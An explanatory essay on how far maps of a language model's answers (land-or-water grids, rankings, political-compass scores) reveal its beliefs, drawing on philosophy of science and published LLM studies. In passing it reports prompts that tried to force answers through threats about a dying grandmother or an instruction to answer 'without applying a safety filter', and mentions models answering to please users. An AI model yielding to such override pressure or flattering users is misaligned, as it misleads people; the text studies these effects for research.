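Interpretationists can't read a belief from an answer alone, because they attribute beliefs and desires together. A model that answers "Land" for a point in the Mozambique Channel may believe the point is land and aim to answer correctly, or believe it is sea and aim to agree with a hint in the prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts this with the study of animals, whose behaviour researchers can interpret by assuming drives such as feeding and fleeing. With language models, researchers are often unsure of the goals as well as the beliefs. In conversation they also have no separate actions to check the words against, so if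 a model contradicts itself, they may not know which statement to count as its belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If a small change in wording produces very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means. They suggest in reply that each session may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the varied answers may all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

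Both replies create problems for output maps, even if they successfully defend the claim that the model has beliefs. henry sent a separate prompt for each of his 16,200 points, so if every session creates a new agent, his map combines the answers of 16,200 agents. If the model is instead trying to please the user, its answers may differ from its beliefs.

Agents that write software give interpretationists more behaviour to interpret, because they divide a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and intentions, but note that the goals come from the user's instructions and that an agent usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. They think the representationalists' question is easier to settle, because researchers can examine all of a model's internals, while the evidence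 from its behaviour is much more limited than the evidence from a person's.

Interpretationists also have to restrict how beliefs lead to actions. Smolin and Wilder infer degrees of belief from some of a model's outputs and use them to predict others. They point out that a single number can encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it is flexible enough. For example, you could write 1 for every "Land" and 0 for every "Water" in henry's grid and put the digits after a decimal point. That number would reproduce the map exactly, but it would make no sense to call it a degree of belief. They therefore require the probability of choosing an action to rise steadily or fall steadily as the belief gets stronger. They ask only whether talk of beliefs helps to predict what a model will do, and set aside whether interpretationism is true.

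### Three levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr provided a way to defend higher-level explanation without a theory of belief. He distinguished three levels at which people can study an information-processing system. At the *computational* level, they ask what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. At the *algorithmic* level, they ask which representations and procedures it uses to approximate that solution. At the *implementation* level, they ask how its physical parts implement those representations and procedures.

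*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) repeats Marr's example of a cash register. The rules of arithmetic explain why the order of the items doesn't affect the total. This explanation is the same whether the machine adds in decimal or binary, and whether it contains gears or chips.

An explanation at the computational level can also predict surprising mistakes. Developers train language models to predict text, so a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in a task where this shouldn't matter. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time for lists of 30 letters but only 17% of the time for lists of 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in writing. It decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when they were likely sentences and 13% of the time when they were unlikely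 strings of words. Researchers could predict this weakness without looking inside GPT-4, though newer models may do better.

The prediction came from knowing what the model's training rewards, which a map of answers does not include. A map is therefore only part of an explanation at the computational level. For the land-or-water task, the division looks like this:

| Level | Question | What the map contributes |
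|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem is the model solving, and how close is it to the ideal answer? | The places where its answers match the coastline and where they miss it, but not why training led to those mistakes |
| Algorithmic | Does the model check the outlines of continents, look up the nearest place, or do something else? | Evidence against methods too coarse to produce the map |
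| Implementation | Which activations and parameters carry out the procedure? | Nothing directly |

Ku and colleagues expect more from maps built on judgements of similarity, which they place at the algorithmic level. Researchers ask a language model how similar two colours or two musical notes are, repeat this for many pairs, and use *multidimensional scaling* to arrange the items so that similar ones are close together. Colours form a wheel, as they do when people make the judgements. Notes form a spiral, because the model generally rates two notes as less alike the further apart they are in pitch, but rates notes an octave apart as more alike again.

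Ku and colleagues say that such arrangements strongly constrain the underlying representation. The spiral counts against a representation that places notes along a straight line, provided the model judges similarity by distance. But Anderson's argument still applies, because a different format with suitable procedures could produce the same ratings. Ku and colleagues also mention Amos Tversky's objection that people's similarity judgements break the rules that distances must obey, which casts doubt on treating them as distances.

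Linguists have similarly disputed whether language models can teach them anything about how people process language. One critic, Resnik, compared sharks, which find prey by sensing electricity, with dolphins, which use echoes. Both animals solve the same problem, but describing it would not reveal how either does so. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to such critics, agrees that researchers must say which level they are explaining and what evidence bears on it. It adds that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from studying sharks, partly by finding out whether the different methods lead to different behaviour.

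### The defence in practice

Some researchers study language models from the top down, in a programme called *LLM psychology*. They infer hidden variables from a model's behaviour, much as psychologists do with people, but they can run much cleaner experiments because they can return to the same point in a conversation as often as necessary and change a single phrase each time. They also warn that a prompt can make a model adopt a character, in which case a hidden variable may describe the character rather than the model as a whole.

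An experiment described by Ku and colleagues shows what a hidden variable can be. Researchers asked language models to match the names Julia and Ben with words such as "home", "wedding", "office" and "salary". Models such as GPT-4 often matched Julia with home and weddings, and Ben with offices and salaries. When asked directly whether women are poor managers, GPT-4 cautiously advised against stereotypes. The associations also affected the models' later decisions, so researchers learned something from them that the direct answer did not reveal. This finding concerns attitudes, but a similar indirect method could reveal factual knowledge that a model does not state when asked.

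Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, explains why studying a model's outputs is still useful when researchers have access to its parameters. They can use the parameters to calculate the response to any particular prompt, but the parameters alone don't show how the model responds to a whole class of prompts. An explanation has to compress the details and generalize beyond them. Trott wants researchers to study both outputs and internal states, for example by using behaviour to find the limits of a model's abilities and then looking inside the model for the mechanisms responsible.

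AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a stronger case against starting with the parts. It argues that language models are *complex systems*, in which huge numbers of components interact to produce properties that none of them has alone. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to work out what each neuron contributes to a person's thoughts. The commentary also doubts that anyone could reduce a model with terabytes of parameters to an explanation of about a paragraph. A summary that short would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

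This defence of output maps is weaker than it first appears. The temperatures and pressures a weather forecaster uses are averages over molecules, so they are coarse measurements of the system's internal state. AI Frontiers recommends a comparable method for language models, *representation engineering*, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many artificial neurons. The argument therefore supports describing the internals at a higher level rather than in detail, but it does not show that outputs are enough. The point about unusual cases also counts against output maps, because a world map or a ranking is an extremely short summary of a model.

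### The conversing table again

Block's machine, which holds conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table, is a problem for interpretationists. An observer could predict its replies by treating it as a sensible speaker with beliefs about the world, which would be far easier than consulting the table. If predicting behaviour is the only test for belief, then the machine has the same beliefs as a person who would say the same things.

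An interpretationist can accept this result, but then "the model believes there is sea here" gives no information about what produced the answer. Suppose someone changes the table's reply to a question about the Mozambique Channel from "sea" to "land". Its reply about whether a ship could sail there stays the same, because that reply comes from a separate entry. In a person, a change of belief would normally affect both answers. So an interpretationist who attributes beliefs to the table has to give up the idea that a belief is a common cause of the answers it helps to predict.

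The alternative is to add a condition on internals, such as a rule that nothing has beliefs if it only retrieves stored replies. This excludes the table, but it also means that behaviour alone can never prove that a system has beliefs. That may matter little in practice, because a researcher does not need to examine activations to rule out a table that is too large for the model. Stopping at that condition is harder to justify. An interpretationist who denies that a complete list of replies has beliefs needs some reason to attribute them to a model that stores a long list of places and answers from the nearest one. Any reason based on how the answers arise moves the position closer to representationalism.

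No real language model could contain the table, so it doesn't undermine the more modest claim that talking about beliefs is a useful way to predict what real models do. This is the most defensible version of the position. It supports using maps of a model's outputs, but doesn't require that they settle what is going on inside the model.

### Maps that predict nothing

Even the modest version depends on prediction. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, abstract points that people can use to calculate how objects will move. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he had ever lost, is just as precisely defined but useless.

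Any set of replies gives a model a position on a political compass, so that position could be like either of these. It is useful if knowing it helps someone predict replies that weren't used to calculate it.

Astrology also has an elaborate system of patterns, and Dennett observed that people have got rich by selling those patterns but never by betting on them. If an output map only rearranges the answers used to make it and doesn't help predict others, it doesn't explain the model's answers even by the defenders' own standard.

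## The conditional reply: a map is a hypothesis that must predict and survive interventions

Some people agree with the critics that fitting a map to a model's answers proves very little, but also agree with the defenders that a map can explain behaviour without describing every part of the mechanism. They treat an output map as a hypothesis about the model, and its value depends on which answers would count against it and whether anyone has looked for them.

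### Why a good fit is cheap

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an extreme example of how easily a map can be fitted. In a 1988 book, he argued that an ordinary rock carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, set out the argument and replied to it.

The computations are those of a *finite-state automaton*, the kind of machine that Moore studied. An automaton with no inputs might alternate between states A and B once a minute, going through ABABABA in seven minutes. Radiation and gravity keep disturbing a rock, so its exact physical condition never repeats. Each minute from 12:00 to 12:07 therefore has its own set of conditions, s1 to s7. Putnam defined a physical state a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and another, b, as "s2, s4 or s6". Under these labels, the rock goes through abababa and matches the automaton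 at every step. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. As Shagrir notes, the philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, an early word processor.

The match is perfect, but it comes entirely from the labels. A researcher who keeps adjusting a schema until a model's answers fit it risks the same result.

Chalmers replied that implementing a computation requires more than matching it on a single run. Whenever the rock is in a state that counts as A, it must move to one that counts as B, even if its surroundings are slightly different. Putnam's argument gives no reason to think it would. The automaton may also have rules for states that didn't occur in that run, such as C to D and D to E, and the rock would need states that follow those rules too.

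Chalmers then found that these conditions were still too weak. Any object with a reliable clock and a "dial", meaning a part that stays in whatever position it is put in, meets them for every automaton without inputs. Inputs make the task harder, because the object must also respond correctly to inputs it never received. But an object with the right outputs, a dial and a complete record of its past inputs still qualifies. Chalmers compares two machines that take numbers as input. The first always outputs 0. The second works out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. Under these conditions, the first machine implements the second once it has a dial and an input recorder, which Chalmers found hard to accept.

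He solved this by describing a system's state as a set of parts that can vary independently. The system must behave correctly for every combination of parts, and very few objects could do this for a complex computation. The natural way to test such a claim is to change one part and see what else changes.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) objected that events that never happen should make no difference. He imagined a robot that looks at a red square and keeps reporting its colour while someone deletes the parts of its program that the red square never triggers, one at a time. Bishop found it implausible that the robot's experience would fade at some point, since everything that actually happens in it stays the same. He may be right about conscious experience, which is his subject. But after the deletions the robot would call a blue square red, so anyone who wants to know what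 it can tell about colours has to consider the parts that the red square never triggers.

### Six weights or fifteen answers

The same point applies to a ranking. Suppose six items weigh 1 to 6, and two systems answer questions about which of two items is heavier. System A stores a weight for each item and compares the two weights. System B stores an answer for each of the 15 pairs and looks it up. Their answers are identical and fit the same one-dimensional map without error, so we can't distinguish the systems by asking about these pairs.

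A single edit to what each system stores can:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored entries | 6 weights | 15 answers |
| Edit | Change item 1's weight from 1 to 7 | Change one answer so that item 1 beats item 6 |
| Answers that flip | All 5 that involve item 1 | 1 |
| Result | A new ranking: 1, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | A cycle: 1 beats 6, 6 beats 2, 2 beats 1 |

The hypothesis that each item has a stored weight also predicts the results of smaller edits. Changing item 1's weight to 3.5 should make the item beat items 2 and 3 but still lose to the other three. Ties aside, no edit to the weights can produce a cycle. System B's 15 answers can be set in 32,768 ways, and only 720 of them form a ranking. If an edit to an unknown system produced a cycle, the system could not be working like A.

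The edit shows that one quantity per item feeds all of that item's comparisons, but not how the system stores it. Another system could store the logarithm of each weight, and changing its entry for item 1 to the logarithm of 7 would flip the same five answers, so Anderson's argument about formats still holds. A researcher studying a language model also has to find a candidate quantity before editing it, and starts without knowing where such quantities are or whether they exist.

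### Five tests, from weaker to stronger

Researchers rarely begin by editing a model's internals. They can first run easier tests on an output map, each of which rules out some ways the map could be misleading. Suppose the map is a ranking of cities by population, fitted to a model's choices between pairs of cities.

1. *Held-out items.* The researcher fits the scale to some of the pairs and predicts the answers for the rest. Success rules out a map that only restates the answers used to draw it, as Putnam's labels restate the rock's history. System B would pass, because its stored answers happen to fall in order.

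2. *New wording.* The researcher asks the same questions in other words, in another language or with the options swapped. If the ranking stays the same, it doesn't depend on one particular prompt. It could still come from a stable habit that has little to do with population, such as picking the more familiar name.

3. *A new kind of behaviour.* The ranking should also predict, say, how many hospitals the model gives each city when asked to plan a health service. Success counts against a bare table of pairwise answers, which contains no entry about hospitals.

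4. *A rival map.* A ranking by fame might pass all the tests so far, because large cities tend to be famous. The researcher therefore picks pairs on which the two rankings disagree. Venice is far more famous abroad than Zibo, a Chinese city with many times its population. This test rules out only the rivals that someone thought to include.

5. *An intervention with a prediction stated in advance.* The researcher changes the quantity that the map supposedly measures, having already written down which answers should change and which should not. Beside it goes a control intervention, an equally large change to something that should make no difference. If the prediction holds and the control does little, the quantity doesn't merely accompany the real cause, and the effect isn't just what any disturbance would produce.

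The order is only a rough guide, because a vague prediction makes any test easy to pass. The prediction "some answers will change" is true after almost any edit. In the example with six items, the hypothesis predicts that five particular answers will flip and the other ten will stay the same. An edit that scrambled all 15 answers at random would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of producing that pattern.

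Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, used advance predictions in a study of how language models value cleaner rivers. They told each model to advise a household with a stated income on whether to vote for an improvement that would cost it a given tax each year. After an exploratory first round, and before the second, they recorded some of their predictions in version control, which keeps a dated history of every change to a file. They predicted, for example, that a model should accept a higher tax for a richer household and shouldn't value a large region less than a small area inside it that contains the household's home.

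These predictions concern values, but the same procedure works for knowledge. Alexander and Kling warn that passing such tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are correct, and that a model could pass by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income minus a discount for distance. To distinguish this rule from careful weighing, a researcher would need a scenario where the two give different amounts. This is the test against a rival map.

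### What would happen if things were different

The reason to value interventions so highly comes from *interventionism*, a theory of causes and explanations. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. One of his examples is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

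E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge doubles the field, doubling the distance halves it, and using iron instead of copper makes no difference. Woodward thinks that information of this sort is sufficient for an explanation, even where no law of nature applies.

On this view, a scale fitted to a model's answers could explain them if its scores could be used to answer such questions correctly. This seems easier to satisfy than Kaplan and Craver's requirement that each variable correspond to something in the mechanism. It is still stricter than requiring successful prediction, because a barometer can predict a storm even though turning its needle by hand won't cause one.

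Turning the needle is a good test because it disturbs so little else. Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention on X, made to find out whether X affects Y, are roughly these:

- The change in X is due entirely to the intervention.
- The intervention affects Y, if at all, only through X.
- The intervention does not coincide with other causes of Y.

Lowering the air pressure would also move the needle, but it would break the second condition because pressure affects the weather directly.

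Woodward calls a generalization *invariant* if it continues to hold under interventions on the conditions it mentions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may stay true when the weather changes, but it isn't invariant, because a penny put into the pocket does not become a dime. A ranking of cities based on a model's answers might likewise only summarize those answers. To test this, a researcher could tell the model that a million people have moved to Louisville and then ask about pairs of cities again. If the model compares cities by something like a population score, Louisville should do better against every city near it in size, and the answers about Chicago and Denver should stay the same. If only one or two answers about Louisville change, the ranking summarized the old answers without capturing what they depend on.

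According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, philosophers often complain that manipulability theories of causation are circular and too closely tied to what people can do. Woodward answers the second complaint by counting natural events as interventions. He partly concedes the circularity, because his conditions for an intervention use the idea of a cause and so can't define it from scratch. But a person can find out whether turning a barometer's needle affects the weather other than through the reading, without already knowing whether barometer readings cause storms.

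### Deciding beforehand what counts as an intervention

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, found a form of circularity that is harder to avoid. They introduce it with a dialogue in which Omar has measured two related quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual spread of values.

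On Omar's first attempt, B varies widely instead of staying at 5, so Sofia asks him to try again. On his second, B is always 5 but A is always 1, which contradicts her prediction. She tells him he must have changed A as well. His third attempt gives the result she predicted, and she takes this as proof that she was right.

Sofia could not have lost, because her prediction is part of her test for whether an action counts. She accepts an action as "setting B to 5" only if A stays as it was. If B actually caused A, she could dismiss every result that showed this as another of Omar's mistakes. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action counts as an intervention exactly when its results match what the model predicts for that intervention, then every causal model that fits the original observations passes every test.

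To escape this, a researcher needs what they call an *interpretation*, a rule for which actions in the world count as which interventions in the model. A causal model is then *interventionally valid* under that rule if the following holds for every action and every intervention considered:

if action a counts as intervention d, then the distribution observed under a equals the distribution the model predicts for d.

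A failed prediction may therefore be the fault of the model or of the rule.

Finding a good rule is difficult. Four requirements sound reasonable:

- An action that has exactly the predicted effects of an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions the researcher is considering.
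- An action that creates dependencies absent from the model's diagram does not count as an intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that for any action that changes the data, only the circular rule meets all four, so researchers have to give up at least one. They could count any action that fixes B at 5 as setting B, whatever happens to A. Omar's second attempt would then have refuted Sofia's model. This rule can be too harsh, since he may have disturbed A by accident. Researchers could instead count only the simplest action that fixes B at 5, but they would then have to agree on what makes an action simple.

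The paper's cholesterol example, which uses invented numbers, shows how a badly chosen variable can fail. In it, a heart-disease score rises by 2 for each extra unit of LDL cholesterol and falls by 1 for each extra unit of HDL. A researcher who records only total cholesterol sees the score rise by half a unit, on average, for each extra unit. But raising total cholesterol by one unit has no single effect, because the result depends on whether the added unit is LDL or HDL.

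The axis of an output map may be a total of this kind. If a model's score for a city combines population and fame, a researcher could raise the score by the same amount by changing either one, but get quite different answers about hospitals depending on which one changed.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply their argument to attempts to make a language model more honest. Developers could train the model on people's ratings of its answers or have it follow written principles. Scientists have no shared understanding of whether these are the same intervention, so a theory of the model's honesty has to specify the intervention, including its possible effects on the model's other characteristics.

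In the example with six items, suppose a researcher changes item 1's weight to 7 and only the comparisons with items 2 and 3 flip. A supporter of the hypothesis could say that the edit must have set the weight to about 3.5 instead. That might be true, but unless a separate measurement of the weight confirms it, it's the same reply Sofia gave. The researcher should therefore write down beforehand what the edit will be, which quantity it should change, and how to check that quantity without using the answers the hypothesis predicts.

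### Editing the prompt or the activations

Whether changing the prompt is enough depends on the hypothesis. A prompt edit is the right intervention for testing how a model's answers depend on what people tell it, because the researcher controls every character and knows exactly what changed. The Louisville experiment tests a hypothesis of this kind.

If the hypothesis is that an internal quantity produces the answers, a prompt can change that quantity only indirectly. The sentence about people moving to Louisville may raise the model's internal estimate of the city's population. It also mentions Louisville an extra time, which might make the model more likely to reply with that name, and this would break Woodward's second condition. A control prompt could say that a million people in the city's history had owned a red coat. That sentence mentions the name and the number but has little bearing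 on the current population. Even edits that look trivial need such controls. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) opens with a study in which changing the labels on two options reversed many of the moral preferences that earlier research had reported.

Prompts can't reveal some differences between systems. The two machines that Chalmers described both output 0 for every number. But an engineer could make the complicated machine pick out primes by changing its output for them from 0 to 1, while the simple machine has no separate rule for primes to change.

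Editing activations targets the supposed cause more directly than changing the prompt does, but a direction that a probe finds may carry information about fame as well as population. A large edit may also put the network into a state that no prompt would produce, in which case its behaviour is weak evidence of how it normally works. Researchers usually guard against these problems by trying an edit of the same size in an unrelated direction, varying the size, and checking answers that should stay the same. The evidence is stronger if telling the model about new residents changes the same answers, in the same direction, as raising the supposed population score inside it.

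### Whether the map measures what its name says

A map can pass demanding tests even when what it measures has been given the wrong name. A researcher might find an internal quantity that controls a model's answers about which city is larger, call it "population", and learn later that it tracks how often a city appears in the news. Psychologists call this a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is named after.

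Lin argues that research on language models needs both this kind of evidence and good experimental design, because researchers often use the same answer both as a measurement and as the result of an experiment. A change in an unreliable measurement after an intervention means little, and if the experiment is badly designed, an effect of the prompt may look like evidence for the property.

*Convergent* evidence is agreement between different measures of the same property. Alexander and Kling asked models to vote yes or no at fixed tax levels and to state the highest tax they would recommend. The two formats should give similar amounts, but for some older models they did not.

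*Discriminant* evidence shows that measures of different properties give different results when they should. Lin warns that a model may agree with almost every flattering statement about itself. It would then score high on both conscientiousness and agreeableness, but both scores would reflect the same habit of agreeing.

*Nomological* evidence comes from how a score fits into a network of relations that a theory predicts. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, illustrates it with reasoning. In a leading theory of human abilities, reasoning covers narrow tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, as well as logic problems and planning. It is also related to working memory and processing speed. A score that rose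 with performance on number sequences but was unrelated to any of the other tasks and abilities should not be called a measure of reasoning.

The theory describes people, and Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may be connected to different things in a language model. He still thinks the theory is a sensible place to start, because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense. Researchers can build such networks more easily for models than for people, since they can give one model as many tests as they like.

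The psychologist Denny Borsboom proposed a stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the property exists in the test taker and differences in it cause differences in the score. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for abilities such as reasoning, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess them as internal attributes. Research on models' internals has so far mainly found mechanisms for narrower tasks, such as recalling where Paris is or adding numbers. Lin gives Borsboom's standard more weight, because scores can have excellent statistics without corresponding to anything in the model.

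Borsboom's standard looks easier to meet for the narrow facts that output maps usually cover, such as whether a point is land or which of two cities is larger. A researcher can search for the corresponding quantity inside the model and change it. For something as broad as political conservatism, a network of predicted relations may be the most that anyone can test for now.

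## Whether the pattern belongs to the model or to the test

When a language model scores in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass, the result may reflect the model itself, the questionnaire's statements, its answer options or the wording around them. Researchers can check by asking the same things in different ways and seeing whether the score changes. They have done this more often with the political compass than with any other output map.

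### From 62 answers to one dot

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two scores between −10 and 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

The test's website does not publish the weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 sets of random answers and working out which formula produced the scores. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one has no effect. On average, an economic statement can move the dot by 1.11 points and a social one by 0.47.

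With these weights, the test can assign political views to a respondent that ignores the statements. Agreement counts in one direction on 31 of the social statements and in the other on only 12. A model that always picked the first option would score 4.36 points from the centre of the social axis. Reversing the order of the options half the time cancels this effect, but then the same model scores exactly at the centre, as does one that answers at random, so either could be mistaken for a moderate.

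### Models that would not choose

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, asked whether language models would take the Political Compass Test at all. They found 12 earlier studies that had given models the test, and ten of those studies used prompts meant to force a choice. They then gave the statements and options to ten models, all several generations old by now, without demanding a choice. Both versions of GPT-4 and one version of GPT-3.5 never picked an option. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for 75.8% of the statements.

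The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. It gave arguments for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22 and refused to answer in only 6. Forcing the model to choose replaces these replies with answers it would not otherwise have given.

How the prompt forces the choice also affects whether a model complies. Röttger and colleagues tried four increasingly insistent instructions, the last of which claimed that the researcher would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The same version of Mistral followed all four, while GPT-4 ignored nearly all of them. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned dire consequences.

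For the two models that complied most, the researchers then varied the opening question in ten ways. Asking how Mistral "perceives" a statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic and social scores from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). A similar change moved GPT-3.5 from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Each shift is about 3 points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart for the 2020 election. Across the ten wordings, Mistral contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings.

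The last experiment asked for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance, instead of multiple-choice answers. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. If the models had expressed different politics in the two formats, we would expect some switches each way, because agreement is left-wing on some statements and right-wing on others. The one-way pattern looks more like a tendency to agree in one format, or to disagree in the other.

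Röttger and colleagues recommend "local rather than global claims", meaning claims about how a model answers in a particular setting. This conclusion is weaker than their title suggests, and it fits their evidence, since the position moved but stayed within the same quarter.

### Later studies with more models and more wordings

The compass is also a poor questionnaire by the standards of survey research. Its makers document little about how they developed or tested it, and one of its statements is about astrology. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, therefore combined the compass with political items from the World Values Survey, which academics have used for decades. They used three versions of each of the 89 statements (the original, a rewording and a political opposite) and ten ways of introducing them. Giving every combination to 11 models three times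 produced 88,110 responses.

Using both left-wing and right-wing statements corrects for a model's habit of agreeing. The researchers take the share of answers that agree with the left-wing statements and subtract the share that disagree, then do the same for the right-wing statements. The final score is the right-wing result minus the left-wing result, divided by two, so it runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sets of statements, so its final score is 0.

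No model clearly came out on the right. In all three families of open models, the chat version was further left than the base model, which is trained to predict text but not to chat, whichever introduction was used. The base models' positions were much less stable. Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond".

The two questionnaires also ranked the models somewhat differently. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, was 0.6 for cultural issues and 0.71 for economic ones. The 11 models form 55 pairs, so about 44 pairs kept their order on cultural issues and about 47 on economic ones. The compass put GPT-3.5 further left than the survey did. These figures leave out about a third of the responses, which an automatic classifier could not label with enough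 confidence and which may well be the most ambiguous.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, compared average scores from four small open models under different conditions. Despite the title, they did not search for latent variables behind the answers. Settings that control the randomness of a model's output made little difference to the scores, but the wording of the prompt had clear effects, especially on the economic score.

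They also trained the models further on four political and four neutral sets of text. Neutral text significantly shifted the social score in 15 of 16 cases and the economic score in 11. Political text significantly shifted them in 13 and 11 cases. Kamal and colleagues argue that nobody changes their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so the test may not measure in models what it measures in people. But they did not test any people, and further training changes a model's parameters, which is more drastic than giving someone a text to read. The training may have changed the models' political answers in general or only how they answer questionnaires, and we can't tell which from the compass score.

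### Fourteen languages and 300 versions of the test

Debevc and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer labels, option order and other features. They read the probabilities of the four options directly, much as henry did with "Land" and "Water", so random sampling of answers did not affect the scores.

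A change of language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The researchers also told the models to answer as characters such as a libertarian right-winger or an authoritarian left-winger. These characters mostly kept their relative positions in all 14 languages, and scores differed much more between characters than between languages. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 by default, 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist.

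Debevc and colleagues think the models probably apply broadly the same political picture in every language, though the coordinates shift somewhat. The characters are good evidence that the larger models know what a Marxist would say, and this finding carries over to other maps of what a model knows about groups and doctrines. They are weaker evidence that a model's default position reflects its own values, because a model can know the positions across the whole compass without holding any of them.

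The answers to individual statements are more informative about the default position. The table shows how often a model's most likely answer was towards the left on economic statements and towards the libertarian end on social ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Model | Economic statements | Social statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% |
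| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% |

The larger models' lean therefore extends across many statements. Gemma 3 1B sits near the centre because its answers have no detectable political direction, so it would be wrong to call it centrist.

One variant of the prompt told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out an answer before choosing, this variant raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step scale. Agreement that a one-party state has an advantage in efficiency rose by 1.22 steps, and agreement with the statement about astrology by 1.20. Debevc and colleagues picked out these examples after the fact, but astrology is a useful control because it has little to do with politics. The models seem to have become more willing to agree with whatever statement they were given, which moved their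 compass scores in the authoritarian direction.

More consistent results are not necessarily more accurate. When Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, their positions varied less from one version of the test to another. They also moved 0.33 points to the left on average, so the reasoning did more than remove noise. Some of the shift may be due to other settings that differed between the two modes.

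A difference between languages could also come from the translators. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds paraphrases and separate machine translations to the official English, Spanish and French versions of the compass. Models are also sensitive to the prompt outside the compass. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) used 39,820 choices that 1,991 people in Chile had already made between policies. Its experiments varied the order of the two options and whether the prompt included the person's own political position.

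### Whether "left" is a single property

Even a stable position would not prove that the axes suit the model. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), 24 models scored left of centre on average on four political tests. The agreement between tests supports the result, but tests that share a format can share its faults, and all four assume that a left-right axis exists.

Ceron, Falk and colleagues questioned that assumption in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024). They tested models on 239 policy statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They asked about each statement in several wordings, negated it, reversed its meaning and swapped the order of the answers. For each model, they kept only the statements on which its position stayed consistent across all these changes, which happened more often with larger models.

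On the remaining statements, the larger models agreed more with left-wing parties overall. They favoured environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order, which is usually a right-wing cause. They had no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy. A single left-right score would average these positions into a mildly left-wing result and hide the disagreement between them. Ceron and colleagues say that these models have political biases but no consistent political worldview.

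Debevc and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models to answer as authoritarian left-wingers. With the smallest model excluded, 74% of the economic answers were left-wing, as requested, but only 48% of the social answers were authoritarian, which is about what chance would produce. The models may have seen few examples of this combination, or their safety training may discourage it. The compass's scoring may also not match what an authoritarian left-winger would say.

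The kind of question matters for recent models too. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract questions from a Swiss voting-advice website and on real Swiss referendums. The models looked progressive on the abstract questions and centrist on the referendums, so a map based on either set alone would have been wrong about the other.

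### When one ranking is not enough

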